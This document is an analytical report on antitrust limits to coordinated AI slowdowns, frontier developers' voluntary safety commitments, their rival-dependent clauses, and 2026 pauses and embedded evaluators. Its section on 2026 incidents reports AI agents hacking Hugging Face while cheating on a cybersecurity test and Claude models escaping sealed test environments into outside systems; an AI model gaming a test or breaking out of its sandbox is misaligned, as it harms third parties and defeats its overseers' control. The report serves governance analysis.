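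An auditor works best when someone else can act on its findings. The nuclear operators' inspections had this advantage because their insurer could charge a badly run plant more and the regulator could close it. A certificate has a similar effect if each customer decides independently to require it. If the certified firms instead agree to cut off a rival, they recreate the antitrust problem that the auditor was supposed to avoid.

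An exemption and a mandate differ most in how they affect free riders. An exemption lets willing companies make a binding agreement, but other companies can still stay out and take their customers. A mandate covers everyone, and Felstead points out that obeying a binding law is plainly not a conspiracy. Informal support from officials doesn't provide the same protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

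### Would an AI slowdown be legal?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a clear offer of conditional cooperation. Felstead thinks a formal agreement on such terms would risk being illegal per se, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products.

Felstead applies this reasoning to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and high if they all sign an agreement. If each has a separate contract with the same auditor, the risk is in between, since one developer's failed test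 would still stop another's work. Felstead notes that commitments, notifications, verification and penalties make a pause more effective, but also help prove that an illegal agreement exists.

Lawyers and officials disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is, partly because they are discussing different activities. American authorities said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for sharing information about vulnerabilities, but says it doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The same article quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*,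 also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Kanter and Miller could both be right about joint testing even if a joint slowdown is illegal.

Some of the disagreement is about the slowdown itself. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He relies on the ancillary restraints doctrine, which permits a restriction that supports a larger legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, worries that the developers have created a legal problem for themselves by describing the slowdown as the goal. He thinks they should have emphasized joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence.

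Bergmayer's approach seems safer, because the restriction would support a legitimate collaboration. Lawrence's argument is harder to use for a general limit on progress, since a court would have to accept that less competition now would produce more later. Roger Alford, another former official of the division, warns that an agreement not to introduce safety measures could count as collusion on quality, which is close to what the German carmakers did.

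The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge qualifying research under the rule of reason, and companies that register a project in advance face only single damages instead of triple. But Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes this protection as partial and suggests that companies may need government support or a new law. Even developers with a good defense might not want to test it, since they could face years of litigation from customers and state attorneys general.

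### The request for an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Indian Express) quotes him as asking for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By 7 October the requests had apparently grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

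The industry was divided on this. OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and its chief lobbyist said the three didn't need a waiver to discuss it. But talking about safety is legally much easier than agreeing to delay a product, so a slowdown might still need an exemption.

Officials were skeptical. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be deeply suspicious of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because both could protect them from new competitors. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. Critics of large companies also objected, including Hanley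 and Rao (2026), whose *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* calls the request a ruse.

AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it. This is a reason to let outsiders set the threshold, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would fail to reduce the danger.

Official guidance could provide a compromise. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agencies were working on new ones. One research group has proposed protecting joint research by companies with a combined market share below 25 percent. That would probably help little with a slowdown, which works only if nearly all the leading developers take part.

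In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but many wanted guidance from the agencies. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, had already said that any leading AI developer with a concern would get a meeting. Several of the experts suggested business review letters, in which the department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. But a favorable letter wouldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

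Four paying AI subscribers had already filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

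Public endorsements alone seem weak evidence of an agreement under *Twombly*, especially if the companies were also asking for government action, since competitors are allowed to lobby together for a law. Private messages about how much each company would slow down would be far stronger evidence. As of early December 2026, it seems that no court has ruled on the case, and no company appears to have received an exemption or other antitrust clearance for a slowdown.

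By the end of November, Anthropic was emphasizing approaches that need no agreement between rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported on 30 November that both companies' leaders had called for stricter rules and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases. Amodei had written in September that regulation would be the most effective method because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate (quoted in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, The American Conservative).

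## Voluntary commitments among frontier AI developers

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier developers, have made separate safety pledges and watched whether their rivals keep theirs. They don't need an antitrust exemption to do this. Three of them have put in writing how their restraint depends on other developers, which is unusual in a voluntary program. A series of security incidents in 2026 tested these promises.

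### Who signed and who performed

Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, in three waves beginning in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public information to score each company on a rubric. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The six highest-scoring companies, all with at least 60 percent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

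A low score may mean that a company did little or that it published little. The government created no way to monitor the commitments, and their wording was often vague. The study also doesn't compare signatories with companies that didn't sign, so even OpenAI's score of 83 percent doesn't show substantive participation. Large developers might have tested their models just as thoroughly without a pledge.

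At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a more demanding promise, which 20 eventually joined. They agreed to define intolerable risks, publish a framework for managing them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below their own thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

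Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was third in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Nine more companies have published one since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Governments asked all of these companies to publish a framework as part of the Seoul pledge, so most of the frameworks that came after Anthropic's could be a response to that request rather than to Anthropic's example. Only OpenAI's clearly came too early for that explanation.

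*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against risk-management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted every leading practice found in a rival's framework would have scored 54 percent.

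The gap between 34 and 54 percent suggests that matching rivals was not a strong motive. Every developer could read the other frameworks and easily copy a paragraph, although keeping the promise in it may be harder.

These scores rate the developers' documents rather than their conduct, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since the scoring. No study seems to have scored how well developers kept their promises in 2026. In a paper on AI auditing, Brundage (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate.

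### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy came close to an unconditional promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still said "we will pause training" if a model needed stronger security than the company had.

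Under an exception in a footnote to that version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026 Anthropic made the condition much more prominent. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. It describes this as a "collective action problem", arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

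In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025).

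Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had the broadest condition: the company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Google DeepMind had dropped these words by September 2025, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lets the company consider other public models' safeguards when it decides whether a release is acceptable.

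| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead | It delays until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | All competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures | It matches or exceeds them, and delays until it can |
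| Anthropic, since February 2026 | One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | It makes a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may adjust its own requirements, within limits |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | It may not adopt its own |
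| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similarly capable public models have few safeguards | It may treat the added risk from its own release as low |

Only Anthropic promises, in its current policy, to do more when its rivals do more. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses only allow them to do less if others do.

Even Anthropic's promise to match its competitors is hard to trigger, because it requires "strong evidence" that all the relevant competitors can make a strong case for safety. If each competitor independently has an 80 percent chance of meeting this standard, the chance that all of them meet it is 41 percent with four competitors and 13 percent with nine. In the Zurich experiment, by contrast, players responded to the average contribution of the others, so a single free rider lowered a conditional cooperator's contribution without eliminating it.

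These clauses describe conditional cooperation, but they are weak evidence of reciprocity. In the laboratory, a token benefits the group by the same amount whatever the others give. Google DeepMind (2025) argues that AI security is different because one developer's precautions lose much of their social value if the rest of the field doesn't take them. If so, even a completely selfless company would make its effort depend on what its rivals do, and a selfish company could use the same argument as an excuse.

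The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help building a weapon can choose the least protected model, so one company's safeguards may achieve little. But a company that reduces its own risk of accidents lowers the overall risk even if the others do nothing. If five developers each run a 2 percent risk of a catastrophic accident every year and one eliminates its risk, the annual chance of at least one accident falls from 9.6 to 7.8 percent.

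Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. It doesn't claim that it loosened its policy because rivals had already failed to cooperate. In laboratory experiments, too, people contribute less when they merely expect others to contribute less. But a company that expected tougher competition would also have had a selfish reason to loosen its policy.

The conditions also don't limit what Anthropic can do on its own. Since April 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* has said that the company might pause in other circumstances, and the July version says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

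### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has also disclosed break-ins, in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off and then got into outside organizations' systems.

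In August, OpenAI paused several kinds of work involving its next model, Astra, because they didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had been unable to rule out that Astra could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with little human help.

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it was still pausing training or holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to make them safe. Anthropic's leaders have cited pauses at their own company.

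If OpenAI had paused as a conditional cooperator, we would expect the length of the pause to depend on whether its rivals paused too. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, instead said that staff couldn't continue their work until training met the company's new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This was a statement to the press, but it fits the events, since the pauses came after OpenAI's own incident and test results.

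The two companies could have paused at about the same time even if neither had known about the other's pause. Both had models that could break into real systems, and both ran tests that failed to contain them. Manski calls this a correlated effect, as when two plants install the same safety valve after each has had an explosion.

The companies may still have learned from each other. Anthropic announced its break-ins after OpenAI had disclosed the one at Hugging Face, and that disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. That would be a useful peer effect, but it could occur even if Anthropic had no wish to do its fair share.

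The pauses also served the companies' own interests. A developer whose agents hack other firms risks lawsuits, and a model that escapes its test environment can damage the developer as well as the public. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pauses slowed progress, because they don't know what the companies would otherwise have trained. Better evidence of reciprocity would be a developer that had no incident of its own but stopped profitable work because its rivals had stopped. No such case seems to have become public in 2026.

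### Matching promises and what followed

The clearest peer effect among AI developers came on September 12, when Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same that day. Public concern about the incidents could explain why both men wanted to promise something, but not why Altman made the same promise so quickly.

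However, agreeing to match a promise takes almost no effort, and OpenAI would have looked worse than Anthropic if it had stayed silent. How far each company carried out its promise is better evidence of whether they were cooperating.

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture have also had a joint business group since December 2025, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would pay for the work themselves.

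Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October both developers were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed within three days. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

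On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the details.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
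| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks, and no publishing of results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

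All four have relevant expertise, and some are getting access to unreleased models and training data. But thezvi points out that they have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, can talk only to certain employees, and won't check whether the company follows its own safety rules. An ordinary employee has much broader access.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Two believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The researchers know the company well, but they are not neutral.

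In laboratory experiments, conditional cooperators tend to give a little less than the others do, and OpenAI's agreements may seem to fit that pattern. But Anthropic had not shown much more by then. In October it was still working out what its evaluators could see and how they would report, and no report by an embedded evaluator at either company seems to have appeared by early December. OpenAI could match Anthropic's promises but couldn't yet see how much effort Anthropic would make. The fear that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors also gave both companies a simpler reason to hold back.

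Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a weaker promise at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their systems and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports. Because all six signed at one government event, we can infer little about whether they were following each other, as with the utilities' signing ceremony in 1995.

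The accord may even have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet. The company presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. When a few firms make a demanding promise and the whole industry then makes an easier one, a firm can do less and still claim to be doing as much as its peers.

Meta has joined every round so far, signing the White House and Seoul commitments, publishing a framework and signing the accord. It doesn't seem to have promised embedded evaluators employee-level access, although it faced the same public pressure as its rivals. Meta therefore seems to match its peers on the common minimum but not when one of them goes further. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it also wasn't trying to recover from a publicized break-in by its own models.

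### Which earlier program this resembles

Frontier AI has so few leading developers that their heads could all meet in one room. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. The advocacy group ARI (2026) proposes a federal law limited to a handful of well-resourced developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. In number of firms, frontier AI is closer to the nuclear industry, which had 26 utilities in 2010, than to the chemical association with its 180 members.

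Once there, they would know much less about each other than the nuclear executives do. Outsiders have a fair chance of detecting the training of a frontier model because it takes so many chips and so much money, but they have no comparable way to measure how safe the model is. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to draw conclusions from a test beyond the specific setting. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that no agreed methods exist for measuring loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself. In this respect AI developers are more like the members of Responsible Care, who could read each other's reports without learning how much work lay behind them.

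A promise to stop training might therefore be easier to verify than a promise to train carefully. But a developer could pause one large run and continue with many small ones. So far, outsiders have also had to rely mostly on companies' own accounts of their pauses.

Rivals outside the agreements matter more for AI than in most earlier programs. A chemical company that cut its toxic releases helped its neighbors even if a foreign competitor did nothing, but an AI developer that withholds a dangerous capability may achieve little if a competitor releases it a month later. The US accord doesn't bind Chinese developers, and the three that signed the Seoul commitments hadn't published frameworks by late 2025.

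Governments could pressure some of these outsiders through the supply of advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reports that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in producing these chips. This concentration makes a rule easier to enforce, but it doesn't give a foreign developer a reason to cooperate voluntarily.

The threat of regulation is real but uneven. Three US states have passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, and GovAI reports that the developers' own frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California and New York and for the EU's AI Act. OpenAI now publishes a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European requirements. A company that keeps publishing its safety practices may therefore simply be obeying the law.

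The accord signaled that no federal regulation was coming for now. But ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models without stating its criteria. If so, a developer had good reason to attend a White House ceremony, because the same officials might decide when it could sell its next product. Some companies may have joined the 33/50 program with a similar hope of regulatory relief.

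Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published proposals for a federal law. This looks like regulatory preemption only if the law they want is weaker than the state laws it would replace. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed one federal proposal and warns that it could cancel state laws years before a federal system was ready. During that gap, developers would answer mainly to each other.

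### A peer-review body for AI

Some researchers want AI developers to copy industries where companies have worked together on safety. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) cite the examples of aviation and nuclear power to argue that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum could play an important part in making frontier AI safer. Developers know more about their models than most officials do, just as nuclear operators knew more about their reactors.

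OpenAI and Anthropic have tried a small version of peer review. In August 2025, they published the results of testing each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found "concerning behavior" in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users sought help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models were less resistant to some attempts to get around their safeguards.

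The companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests, so each took a small risk by cooperating. But they tested only public models, and both had released newer ones by the time the results appeared. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, visit working plants and watch the staff.

Afina and Lewis (2023) argue in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that comparing AI to nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. Their objection doesn't apply directly to inspections among power companies, which have nothing to do with weapons, but there are more specific reasons to doubt that the operators' model would work for AI developers.

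Competition makes it harder for AI developers to inspect each other than it was for nuclear utilities, which lent each other inspectors and mostly had little to fear from sharing what they knew. AI developers are considering rules that would stop an evaluator from working at two laboratories at once, and they might have employees watch evaluators as they work. Inspectors who have seen only one laboratory can't easily compare it with the others, and the nuclear grades were embarrassing because of such comparisons. A permanent staff of inspectors who don't work for any developer could solve part of this problem, but developers would still have to trust them with their secrets.

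A second problem is measurement. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly leaves a clear record, while experts still disagree about how to test whether an AI model would deceive its developer. If the peer-review body gave every laboratory a grade from 1 to 5, the companies could reasonably dispute what the grades meant. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns against the government developing its measures with the firms it will measure. A body run by those firms would have an even greater conflict of interest.

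The most serious difference is that nobody enforces the evaluators' findings. Nuclear operators have to answer to their insurer and their regulator, but an AI developer with a bad evaluation might face only criticism, and it can choose another evaluator next time. If other developers punished it, they would risk breaking antitrust law.

ARI's proposal would supply part of the missing pressure. The federal government would hold each developer's safety framework to minimum standards and could ask a court to stop the development or use of a system that seriously threatened the public. Peer reviewers' warnings could then have more effect on AI developers, just as the nuclear inspectors' warnings had much more effect at Peach Bottom once the regulator had closed the plant.
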